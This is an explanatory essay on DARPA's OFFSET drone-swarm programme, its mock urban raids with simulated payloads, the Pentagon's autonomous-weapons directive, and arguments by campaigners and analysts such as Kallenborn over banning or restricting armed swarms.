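# DARPA's OFFSET programme in the debate over autonomous weapons, drone swarms and human control

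## What OFFSET's swarms did and how DARPA described them

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the US military. It ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to let a small infantry unit fighting in a city use up to 250 small aerial drones and ground robots at once, without a separate pilot for each machine. Timothy Chung managed the programme from DARPA's Tactical Technology Office. Two contractors, Raytheon BBN Technologies and Northrop Grumman, each built a complete system of robots, software and controls. In field experiments at military training sites, the two teams sent their robots into mock towns on missions against a simulated enemy. By the end, a single person was directing more than 100 machines.

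OFFSET's robots carried no weapons, but the exercises still became evidence in the argument over whether machines should be allowed to select and attack targets. Some people see the exercises as a test of reconnaissance and human-robot cooperation, while others see them as groundwork for swarms that fight.

### Terms

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate towards a shared goal and that a person directs as a group. Roboticists often reserve the word for large numbers of identical machines with biologically inspired behaviour. OFFSET's swarms mixed wheeled rovers, quadcopters and small fixed-wing aircraft. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, their account of the Northrop Grumman system, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that "multi-robot system" is the more accurate name.

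An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses much the same definition. A drone that finds its own way across a town and photographs a building is autonomous but is not an autonomous weapon system.

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves that attack. If the human is on the loop instead, the weapon can attack without approval while a person watches and can intervene. Campaigners and many states want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person understands, decides on and can stop each use of force. Supporters of this standard disagree about exactly what it requires.

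### DARPA's public descriptions

DARPA announced OFFSET in December 2016. In *OFFSET Envisions Swarm Capabilities for Small Urban Ground Units* (2016), it argued that robots were already becoming cheap and capable, but that American forces lacked the technology to manage a swarm and a quick way to develop and share swarm tactics. The agency wanted at least 100 tactics for groups of more than 100 robots. It expected them to improve force protection, firepower, "precision effects", and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. "Effects" is a broad military term that can include jamming as well as gunfire, but firepower is less ambiguous. Chung added that future operators should have the tools to "outsmart and outperform urban adversaries".

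Later announcements had a milder tone. In a call for proposals, DARPA (2018) described swarms that would provide "critical insights" to small ground units in places where tall buildings and tight spaces block sight lines and radio links. The agency repeated the phrase in its accounts of the second and third field experiments. DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019) compared the robots' task to that of a fire crew setting up a boundary around a burning building. When the programme ended, DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) emphasised swarm autonomy and human-swarm teaming, meaning the methods by which a person and a group of robots share a task. The undated programme page, DARPA's *OFFSET*, uses only the broad phrase "diverse missions".

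The wording became milder, but the planned missions did not. DARPA's *OFFSET “Sprinters” Encouraged to Share Innovative Ideas for Swarm Systems* (2017) described the first, in which 50 robots would isolate an urban objective within two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes by scouting the area, finding the ways in and out, and forming a perimeter. *DARPA fast tracks drone swarm tech to fight with combat units* (2017), from the trade outlet Defense Systems, described the other two. In the second, 100 robots would conduct a raid across four blocks for one to two hours. In the third, 250 robots would seize eight blocks over four to six hours. The article also listed clearing enemy-held buildings among the swarm's intended tasks.

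More than three years later, Chung (2021) presented the same missions, with the same swarm sizes and durations, in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, a briefing for a Navy network on improvised threats. The briefing gave the purpose of the test scenario as "offensive urban operations". The talk of insights and teaming therefore seems more like a choice of emphasis for the public than a change in what DARPA was building.

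### The field experiments

The person in charge of an OFFSET swarm normally commanded it through tactics, single instructions that software turned into work for several machines, and steered individual robots only occasionally, if at all. Chung compared the mission to a sports game and the tactics to plays. In his description, each play breaks down into behaviours for individual robots, which in turn break down into basic skills such as recognising an object or planning a path.

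*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes, for example, the building surveillance tactic in CCAST, Raytheon's system. The commander picks a building. A central program, the dispatcher, looks for available drones near the building that have the right cameras, then assigns four to inspect the walls and one to inspect the roof. Each drone plans its own route. The drones inspecting walls descend to within a few metres of the ground, and each drone returns to its launch position when it has finished.

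The organisers covered the training sites with AprilTags for the robots to find. These are printed codes, similar to QR codes, that a cheap camera can read. A tag could stand for a doorway, a piece of coded intelligence, a non-combatant, a hostile fighter, a bomb or a high-value target. Some tags came with a small computer and a Bluetooth radio, so that the robot and the object could act on each other.

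DARPA counts six field experiments, numbered from zero. The first was a rehearsal at the New York Fire Department's training site in March 2018, and the second was at Camp Roberts, California, that October. The third, FX-2, which DARPA called its second major experiment, was at Fort Benning, Georgia, in June 2019. In runs of up to 30 minutes, the teams had to locate and isolate a mock city hall, secure an objective inside it and then secure the building.

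FX-3, held at Camp Shelby, Mississippi, in December 2019, was the first raid. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020) describes an opening phase of intelligence-gathering, after which the operators used what the tags had revealed to isolate and secure particular buildings, often leaving part of the swarm to watch the surroundings. FX-4 took place at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington, in the summer of 2020. According to DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020), the task was to find and secure several "simulated items of interest" in a multi-stage scenario. FX-5 was cancelled because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

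Besides the two main contractors, DARPA paid universities and smaller companies for short projects called swarm sprints. In early 2021, Chung put the number of sprints at 35. They produced parts that the main teams could plug in, including software for searching inside a building and a simulated sensor that sees through walls.

### The final exercise, FX-6

FX-6 ran from 3 to 19 November 2021 at the Cassidy training site in Fort Campbell, Tennessee. The site is a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings, including a church, a mosque and an embassy. Staff of the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, who wrote the programme's scenarios, spread 1,901 tags through it, compared with 811 at FX-4. In their scenario, intelligence indicated that someone was developing a weaponised contagion in the compound. An opposing force held the town and had set up defences to protect several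 high-value targets. Friendly forces had a foothold at the southern edge, and the swarm was to enter from there, overcome the defences and secure the targets.

Taranta and colleagues reproduce the mission's four phases. Phase 0 was deployment and reconnaissance, phase 1 was "Combat Action and Isolation of Primary Target Objectives", phase 2 was an urban raid, and phase 3 was the seizure of key terrain. Reconnaissance therefore opened an assault, and it continued in the background because the swarm had to keep the area under surveillance.

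Every robot in Northrop's swarm carried a Bluetooth emitter that stood in for a payload. There were four possible payloads:

- electronic warfare, which disrupts or disables an enemy's equipment
- anti-personnel
- acoustic spoofing, which uses false sounds to mislead
- covering fire, which keeps an enemy pinned down while others move

A robot's payload determined which tagged objects it could affect and influenced how the team deployed it. Each robot in Raytheon's swarm carried one of only two types of payload: an electronic one for tasks such as disabling improvised bombs, or an anti-personnel one that could "secure" an adversary (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*). Some objects responded only when several robots with the right mix of payloads reached them at the same time, so the commander had to coordinate an attack rather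 than simply send the nearest robot.

The simulated enemy could strike first. If a hostile fighter or a bomb "neutralized" a robot, as the teams put it, the robot could do nothing more until a medic revived it. Ground robots drove themselves to a tag that represented a medic, if the swarm had already found one. Drones flew back to the launch area, where a team member walked among them and revived them with a Bluetooth device. The organisers had packed the town so densely with threats that many robots did not get far. Brown and Adams found that on 16 November most of Raytheon's drones were back on the ground within 15 minutes because the enemy had neutralised them, their batteries had run low or they had finished their tasks.

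The teams used the same vocabulary for the enemy. Brown and Adams describe a typical three-step plan: gather intelligence, locate a verified hostile, and "neutralize the verified hostile". Adams and colleagues describe the last step as securing a high-value target in one passage and as neutralising it in another. Neither word has to mean killing, and in the exercise both referred to a short-range radio exchange with a tagged device. But "anti-personnel" and "covering fire" are hard to reconcile with describing the swarm as a source of insights.

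The robots did less than the scenario called for. Northrop's team worked mainly in phase 0 because its rovers could not locate themselves precisely enough to drive through doorways, and the later phases depended on entering buildings. Taranta and colleagues write that the team tried to engage hostiles and breach buildings, but that positioning and sensing errors often stopped it. Scanning went much better. In one typical opening, three fixed-wing aircraft surveyed the town from above, quadcopters followed a minute later to scan three areas more closely, and rovers set off for the northern districts a minute after that. In a run with 100 robots, the swarm detected about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes.

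Raytheon's team moved further into the scenario on at least some days. During the 16 November shift, the commander began the second phase of the team's plan after 54 minutes. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions.

### Reconnaissance programme or groundwork for armed swarms?

The best argument for calling OFFSET a reconnaissance and teaming programme starts with how the robots spent their time. Surveillance was the most common tactic in Raytheon's missions, and continued scanning was the usual activity in Northrop's. Chung's briefing lists the tactics both contractors had written by early 2021, and nearly all the names describe looking, moving, landing or exploring. A few are more forceful, such as "Breach Building" and "Cordon Area", but none contains the word "attack", "strike" or "fire".

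The swarms produced information. In Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, Shane Clark, who led Raytheon's work, said that the robots processed their images on board and sent back only a short notice when they found a door, a hazard or a source of intelligence. Soldiers nearby could follow the swarm's positions on a phone. The hardest problems were flat batteries, lost radio links and drones blocking one another over a crowded launch area, which any large group of robots would face in a wildfire as much as in a battle. When Chung listed what should come after OFFSET, he named more agile robots, better logistics and defences against other people's swarms, but not weapons.

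On this view, the enemy was there mainly to make the exercise difficult. DARPA gave this reading some support when it wrote that the FX-3 scenario was meant to push teams to use large mixed swarms dynamically. A commander who keeps losing robots has to regroup the rest and change the plan, rather than launch it and wait as they could without resistance.

That account fits what the robots did better than what their designers wanted them to do. Northrop concentrated on reconnaissance largely because of faulty positioning, and Taranta and colleagues write that more capable robots would have needed more tactics, "especially in coordinating assaults and securing buildings". They also present their system as the first demonstration that one can control a large swarm in offensive tactical operations. It is hard to explain why a scouting programme with some enemies added for difficulty would have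 needed robots in anti-personnel and covering-fire roles.

In Raytheon's system, the dispatcher matches robots to a task by the equipment they carry, and the commander sees each robot's payload as a symbol beside it. Both contractors wrote their software to treat simulated and physical robots alike. Replacing a beacon with a real weapon would require new hardware, safety engineering and legal review, but the menus, the phased plans and much of the method for assigning robots could probably stay the same. Taranta and colleagues also explain how routines on board a robot can interrupt one another. In their example, a robot recognises a danger it cannot escape, breaks off its journey and engages the threat. If the robot carried a live payload and no person was asked to approve the engagement, that behaviour would come close to the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

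DARPA planned from the start to share successful tactics with the Army and the Marine Corps as they became available. After FX-6, Chung described the swarm's capabilities as "rapidly nearing availability for future operations", and the agency scheduled a demonstration for February 2022 at an Army experiment at Fort Benning.

The documents leave little doubt that OFFSET used no live weapons and that simulated attack was part of its design. The case that it laid groundwork for armed swarms is the stronger one on command, because the teams practised finding a target, choosing robots with suitable payloads and bringing them to it together. That case is much weaker on the attack itself, because the robots simulated it with a Bluetooth signal, which cannot hit a bystander or bring down a wall, and distinguished fighters from civilians by reading a printed code.

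## The Pentagon's case: human judgment without approval of every target

OFFSET became part of the public debate over autonomous weapons in May 2021, when the journalist Will Knight wrote in Wired about the programme's fourth field experiment, held near Seattle the previous summer (in August, according to Knight). Several dozen drones and tank-like ground robots had searched a group of buildings for simulated terrorists. Knight wrote that there were too many machines for one operator to watch closely, so they had instructions to find enemy combatants and eliminate them when necessary. Some detected beacons that represented enemy fighters and attacked them by radio signal.

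Chung told Knight that the exercises explored when a person should and should not make decisions for the robots. If attacks come from several sides at once, people may react too slowly. "Actually, the systems can do better from not having someone intervene," Chung said.

The robots have more freedom in Knight's account than in the engineers' papers. Knight writes that they received an overall objective and used AI to devise a plan. In their papers on the 2021 exercise, Taranta and colleagues and Brown and Adams describe a commander who picked the tactics. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because software did choose which robots to use and which routes they took.

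Senior officers were already asking how much a person should decide. General John Murray, who led the Army Futures Command, had asked an audience at the US Military Academy whether a human could pick out the right targets in a swarm and make a separate decision on each of 100 targets. He also questioned whether the military needed "a human in the loop" at all. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote of the Air Force said the question was unsettled.

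Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Knight that asking only whether a human is in the loop was too crude. He asked whether a person who decides to engage a swarm of enemy drones must also select each drone. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the first version of the Pentagon's policy in 2012, and he later published a commentary on the policy (Scharre, 2023).

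### What Directive 3000.09 requires

That policy, Directive 3000.09, does not depend on the idea of a loop. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains neither the word "loop" nor the word "swarm". It sorts weapons by who selects the targets:

- An autonomous weapon selects its own targets after activation.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
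- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the munition. The operator only has to decide what to attack. That decision may cover a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a group.

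The design of all these weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper of 2018 that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations. The primer adds that human judgment means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sends a weapon into a particular valley for an hour to destroy a certain type of vehicle could therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the vehicles.

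Much of the directive concerns testing. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts and uses countermeasures, and must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is a concern when many robots interact. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Its controls must show the system's status and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. Changes made after the first operational tests require further testing.

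The directive sets no numerical limit on error. Developers must make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful, but only to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive's definition of failure expressly rules out interpreting this to mean that a weapon should never engage.

Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions also need senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve each weapon before formal development. They must approve it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. Among other things, they check that the targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it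 quickly enough to correct bad behaviour.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect occupied bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by engaging only materiel
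- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last, according to the statute's text in the legal archive ETO AGORA.

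The 2023 revision clarified these rules more than it tightened them. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had received only administrative changes in 2017. Breaking Defense, a trade outlet, reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the department's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the policy, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibited no particular weapon. The department's own article on the revision, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), also described the core as unchanged.

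### Three versions of OFFSET under the directive

OFFSET as it flew, with simulated payloads, needed no senior review, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms.

Researchers could probably also build an armed prototype of a successor swarm and test it on a range before the three officials had to approve anything. Smaller programmes enter formal development only after a preliminary design review, and the definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The directive's general rules on design and testing would already apply.

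If the robots carried live weapons and the commander approved each target, the swarm would be a semi-autonomous weapon and would not need senior review, even if software found the targets and chose which robots attacked them. The commander might not have to approve targets one by one, because the directive permits selecting a specific group of targets. It is unclear whether "the fighters in that building" would count as such a group, because the directive's examples are aircraft, tanks and ships.

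The swarm could easily lose this exemption. It would need review if it also had a mode in which it could select targets, even if operators rarely used it. It would also need review if a robot could fire without the commander's approval at a gunman who threatened it. A supervised robot that shot down an attacking drone could fall under a separate exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles, but that exemption covers only materiel targets, not people.

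In the remaining version, the commander gives an armed swarm an area and a type of target, such as armed men within four city blocks, and the robots attack whatever matches. Such a swarm is an autonomous weapon because a type of target is not a specific target group. It would still be one if the commander watched every robot on a screen and could press a stop button. No exemption covers a raid against people, so the swarm would need approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary granted a waiver. A version that could only jam enemy equipment would be exempt.

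The directive does not settle whether 100 robots under one commander are one weapon system or 100. The answer hardly matters for these three cases, but it could matter for later changes. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. A swarm built to accept new robots and tactics would often raise the question of whether it needs another review.

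### Why the Pentagon does not require approval of each target

A rule that a person must approve every target could make a weapon useless in the situations where a military most wants it. When 100 drones attack a base together, they may arrive before anyone can assess each one. Approval also needs a working radio link, which tall buildings can block and an enemy can jam. If every robot has to wait for permission, jamming the link stops the whole swarm from firing. The Congressional Research Service says the main military attraction of lethal autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications are poor or absent.

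A commander who does not approve each target still exercises judgment by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target, and can refuse to use the weapon where civilians are present. The tests show the commander what to expect from the weapon. In another 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service also quotes, the US government argued that automating target identification and engagement could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

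This is a strong argument for defence against drones and missiles, which was Scharre's example and also fits Murray's 100 decisions. But the directive already exempts much of that defence from senior review, provided that the targets are materiel and an operator supervises. OFFSET rehearsed an attack on a town, where printed tags represented non-combatants as well as fighters. Shooting down a misidentified drone usually does the defender little harm, but an attacking swarm that misidentifies a person may kill a civilian.

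The case for an offensive swarm that selects its own targets depends on how well the robots can tell people apart. Chung told Knight that the project assumed algorithms would improve until people could trust them to identify enemies. Knight warned that software trained to recognise a uniform might select someone in similar clothes. OFFSET's robots recognised fighters by printed codes, so the project could not show how soon algorithms would be reliable enough.

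Human supervision is also less reassuring when radio links are lost. An operator cannot stop a robot that is out of contact, so a swarm designed to fight that way could hardly qualify as operator-supervised. It would have to rely on time and area limits set before launch.

### Legal criticism and the defenders' reply

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems they raise. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, warned that it could make the weapons easier to develop rather than control them. The directive's structure gives this objection some support, because it bans no weapon, leaves the department to decide what level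 of human judgment is appropriate, and has the department's own officials conduct the reviews, which they can also waive.

Critics also object to the secrecy. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. Shortly before Human Rights Watch published its own review, an official declined to tell civil society groups whether that had changed. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson also declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology outlet, but defended the directive as a way to ensure that the department can develop and field any autonomous weapons it needs safely, responsibly and lawfully.

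Defenders of the policy instead take the lack of known reviews as a sign that the procedure was already strict and needed no broad rewrite. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis that predates the revision, argued that the reviewers demanded so much evidence that no part of the department had even tried to satisfy them.

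The lack of applications is weak evidence that the procedure is strict. Developers may have been deterred, but they may also have had no such weapon ready or have classed their weapons as exempt, and outsiders cannot tell which. The critics are right about secrecy. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but these go to its defence committees and need not be made public. Still, the procedure has some force, as its defenders say, because a swarm that hunts people by type could not enter service without two high-level approvals or a waiver reported to Congress.

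A more recent complaint is that the definitions no longer fit the technology. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would suit a swarm in which one robot finds a target and software sends others to attack it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), in the legal journal Just Security, also favours an update, though one more limited than an overhaul.

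### The directive's status in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can still judge a weapon only against the 2023 version.

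The memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and says the update should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. It requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, but does not mention human judgment over the use of force. This omission leaves the Pentagon room to change that standard, but does not mean it will drop it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace of the Pentagon's rewrite of its autonomous weapons policy. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked how the department would limit the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and said adversaries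 might deliberately trigger such incidents in hastily fielded weapons so that host countries would restrict American bases.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would write the policy's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its operation, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. Taken literally, those requirements would be hard to reconcile with a swarm meant to fight without a radio link. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

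The Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and is meant to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Each service will add its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

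The command is not yet a working headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

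Under the 2023 directive, the new commander, like every combatant commander, would have to use each weapon within the terms of its approval. If the command also bought or developed weapons, it would have a mix of roles similar to that of Special Operations Command. The directive requires Special Operations Command, the military departments, and the defence agencies and field activities to submit weapons for senior review. The updated text will presumably have to add the Autonomous Warfare Command to that list.

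## The case against armed swarms: a treaty and the mass-destruction claim

Under Directive 3000.09, American officials decide whether a swarm may select its own targets. Opponents of autonomous weapons want international law to settle the matter for every country. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, seeks a treaty that would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people, however many are used. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and terrorism, argues more narrowly that an armed swarm that picks its own targets is a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) if it is large enough, and that governments should treat it as one.

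### What Stop Killer Robots would ban and regulate

The coalition formed in October 2012 and has more than 300 member organisations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page. Its demands changed while OFFSET was running. In April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), as it was then called, called at a UN meeting for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policymakers published in the month of OFFSET's final exercise, instead proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

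The treaty that Stop Killer Robots now proposes would cover every weapon that detects a target and applies force to it because of sensor readings rather than an immediate human command. Within that range, the treaty would ban:

- weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, for example because users cannot limit where or how long they operate, or because the type of target could change during an operation without a person's approval
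- weapons that target people, even if a person controls them

Other autonomous weapons, such as those that shoot down missiles, would remain legal but regulated. Users would have to understand how the weapon works and the setting in which they use it, and limit the area and duration of its use.

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that software will probably struggle, at least in the near term, to tell fighters from civilians or from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It argues that even improved software would lack the judgment to weigh the military value of each attack against the harm to civilians, and that courts might be unable to hold any individual accountable for an unlawful killing. The campaign also argues that targeting people by sensor reduces them to data points, and that only a human decision can morally justify ending a life.

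The Campaign does not appear to have singled out OFFSET. Its policy statement and 2025 briefing mention neither the programme nor swarms, and they set no limit on numbers. But larger numbers make the control it demands harder to achieve, because a user who must predict a weapon's effects has far more to predict when 100 robots are exchanging information and reacting to one another in different streets.

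The treaty would restrict an armed successor to OFFSET much more than the Pentagon's directive would. If a commander sent a swarm into four city blocks to attack armed men, the directive would require senior approval, but the treaty would make the weapon illegal however carefully the commander limited it. A swarm that attacked only equipment could be legal if its users could control its effects. If the commander ordered each attack individually, the treaty probably wouldn't cover the swarm.

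The Pentagon's best examples of machines acting faster than people can involve incoming drones and missiles, and the treaty would still allow autonomous defences against those. The serious disagreement is about attacks on people, where the Campaign's argument from error is stronger than its argument from dignity. An artillery shell cannot recognise a human being either, and a gunner may fire at a map reference without knowing who is there. If choosing a place and time is enough of a human decision for artillery, the Campaign has to explain why it is not enough for a swarm. It could answer that the gunner at least decides where each shell should land.

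The argument from error does not depend on that dispute, and it applies most strongly to fighting in the kind of town OFFSET simulated. The Campaign's briefing quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which finds it "difficult to envisage" combat in which anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the laws of war.

### Tegmark and Russell on weapons without supervisors

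Knight's Wired article on the 2020 exercise quotes Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes autonomous weapons. Tegmark argued that lethal autonomous weapons cheap enough for every terrorist to buy would harm American security, and that they should be "stigmatized and banned like biological weapons". A commission created by Congress had just advised the United States to resist a global ban, and Tegmark predicted that the country would regret that position even more than having armed the Taliban. His quoted remarks don't address how OFFSET's robots behaved.

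Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, links the low cost of drones to their autonomy. His 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, released with the Future of Life Institute, shows fictional swarms of tiny drones that use facial recognition to find and kill people. Russell said the film was meant to show why autonomous weapons would inevitably be weapons of mass destruction: "you can launch as many as you want".

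An attack by ten thousand riflemen requires ten thousand people who agree to fight. A drone attack is limited in the same way if every drone needs its own operator. Weapons that need no supervisor remove that limit, so a few people with enough money could do harm that once required an army.

### Kallenborn's argument, step by step

Kallenborn (2020) tests Russell's claim in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*. The US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies published the study, but the views are Kallenborn's own.

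He defines a swarm as a group of uncrewed machines that share an objective and change their behaviour in response to messages from one another. If people coordinate all the machines directly or programme their movements in advance, he calls them "drones en masse". An armed fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS) is a swarm that carries weapons, moves by itself and selects its own targets.

Whether an AFADS is a WMD depends on the definition of WMD, and an earlier review by the scholar Seth Carus found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some list nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which gives no way to judge a new weapon. Others are based only on effect, so they would include large conventional bombs and even the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kallenborn therefore asks why governments separate WMD from other weapons, and finds three reasons: how much harm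 they do, the moral objections to them, and the unusual ways in which they injure people.

He argues that a swarm can grow large enough to pass any casualty threshold. A swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass virtually all of them. The main limit on size is the difficulty of writing software to coordinate so many drones.

The moral objection to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is that their users cannot confine the harm to soldiers. Wind may carry gas into a town, for instance. Kallenborn argues that an AFADS has the same problem because its software cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. It would have to distinguish a rake from a rifle, and then determine whether a man with a rifle is a farmer or whether a soldier is too badly wounded to fight. Keeping the weapon away from civilians would help. South Korea does this with an automated gun turret on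 its border with North Korea, but the turret cannot move, whereas a swarm might leave its assigned area.

Swarms do not meet the third test, because they can kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. Kallenborn concludes that meeting the other two is enough to make an AFADS a WMD.

Kallenborn accepts that most swarms are not WMD. In his view, an unarmed swarm is not a weapon, and a swarm whose targets people choose is morally no different from any other long-range munition. A swarm with a single armed drone could count as an AFADS but could hardly cause mass casualties, so governments would have to agree on a threshold. He also accepts that future machines may become better at identifying targets, which might weaken the moral objection. He expects swarms to be poor strategic deterrents, because the many defences against drones would make the threat less credible to an enemy than a nuclear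 one.

The classification would have legal consequences. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty restrict where countries may place nuclear weapons "and other weapons of mass destruction", without defining the phrase. Kallenborn argues that both would apply to AFADS. He also suggests debating whether using an AFADS could justify military intervention, and extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires countries to keep WMD away from terrorists. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing any such rules because full autonomy exists mainly in code, as he notes in a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

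The study does not name OFFSET. It cites Chung's earlier academic work on swarms, and its main American example is a Pentagon test of 103 unarmed microdrones. OFFSET's swarms were unarmed, so they would not have met the study's definition of an AFADS.

### AMASS, a much larger DARPA project

Kallenborn applied his argument to DARPA in 2023, after news emerged of its Autonomous Multi-Domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms (AMASS) project. The Debrief's *Pentagon Secretly Working To Unleash Massive Swarms of Autonomous Multi-Domain Drones* (2023) reported that DARPA wanted to command thousands of machines on land, at sea and in the air against an enemy's air defences, missiles and surveillance. OFFSET had aimed for swarms of 250 machines. DARPA expected to spend an initial $78 million on AMASS and classified much of the work.

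According to The Post Millennial's *Pentagon developing drone swarm 'weapon of mass destruction'*, Kallenborn told the Daily Mail that as the swarm grew it would become "virtually impossible for humans to manage the decisions". He said AMASS could in theory be limited to jamming and other non-lethal tasks, but thought this unlikely. He added that a massive swarm "prone to errors" would be a new weapon of mass destruction, a condition the headline left out.

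DARPA told The Debrief that it did not intend to develop drones that could carry out lethal missions independently. It described planning with a human in the loop, limits on where the swarm could operate, and permissions the machines would need before acting. It also wanted software that would fail safely whether or not the radio links worked. AMASS would not be an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS) if a person had to approve its targets, but DARPA did not say that the permissions would require this.

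### Does the argument prove that swarms are different?

Enough artillery shells would also cause casualties above any threshold, but shells are not considered weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn's first premise is therefore not enough on its own to support his conclusion, and he does not claim that it is.

Swarms do differ from artillery in how few operators they need. Firing thousands of shells takes many crews, and any of them might refuse an order or notice that the people under fire are civilians. A large autonomous swarm could need only one decision to attack. People would still have to build, transport, charge and load the machines, so "as many as you want" understates the labour involved.

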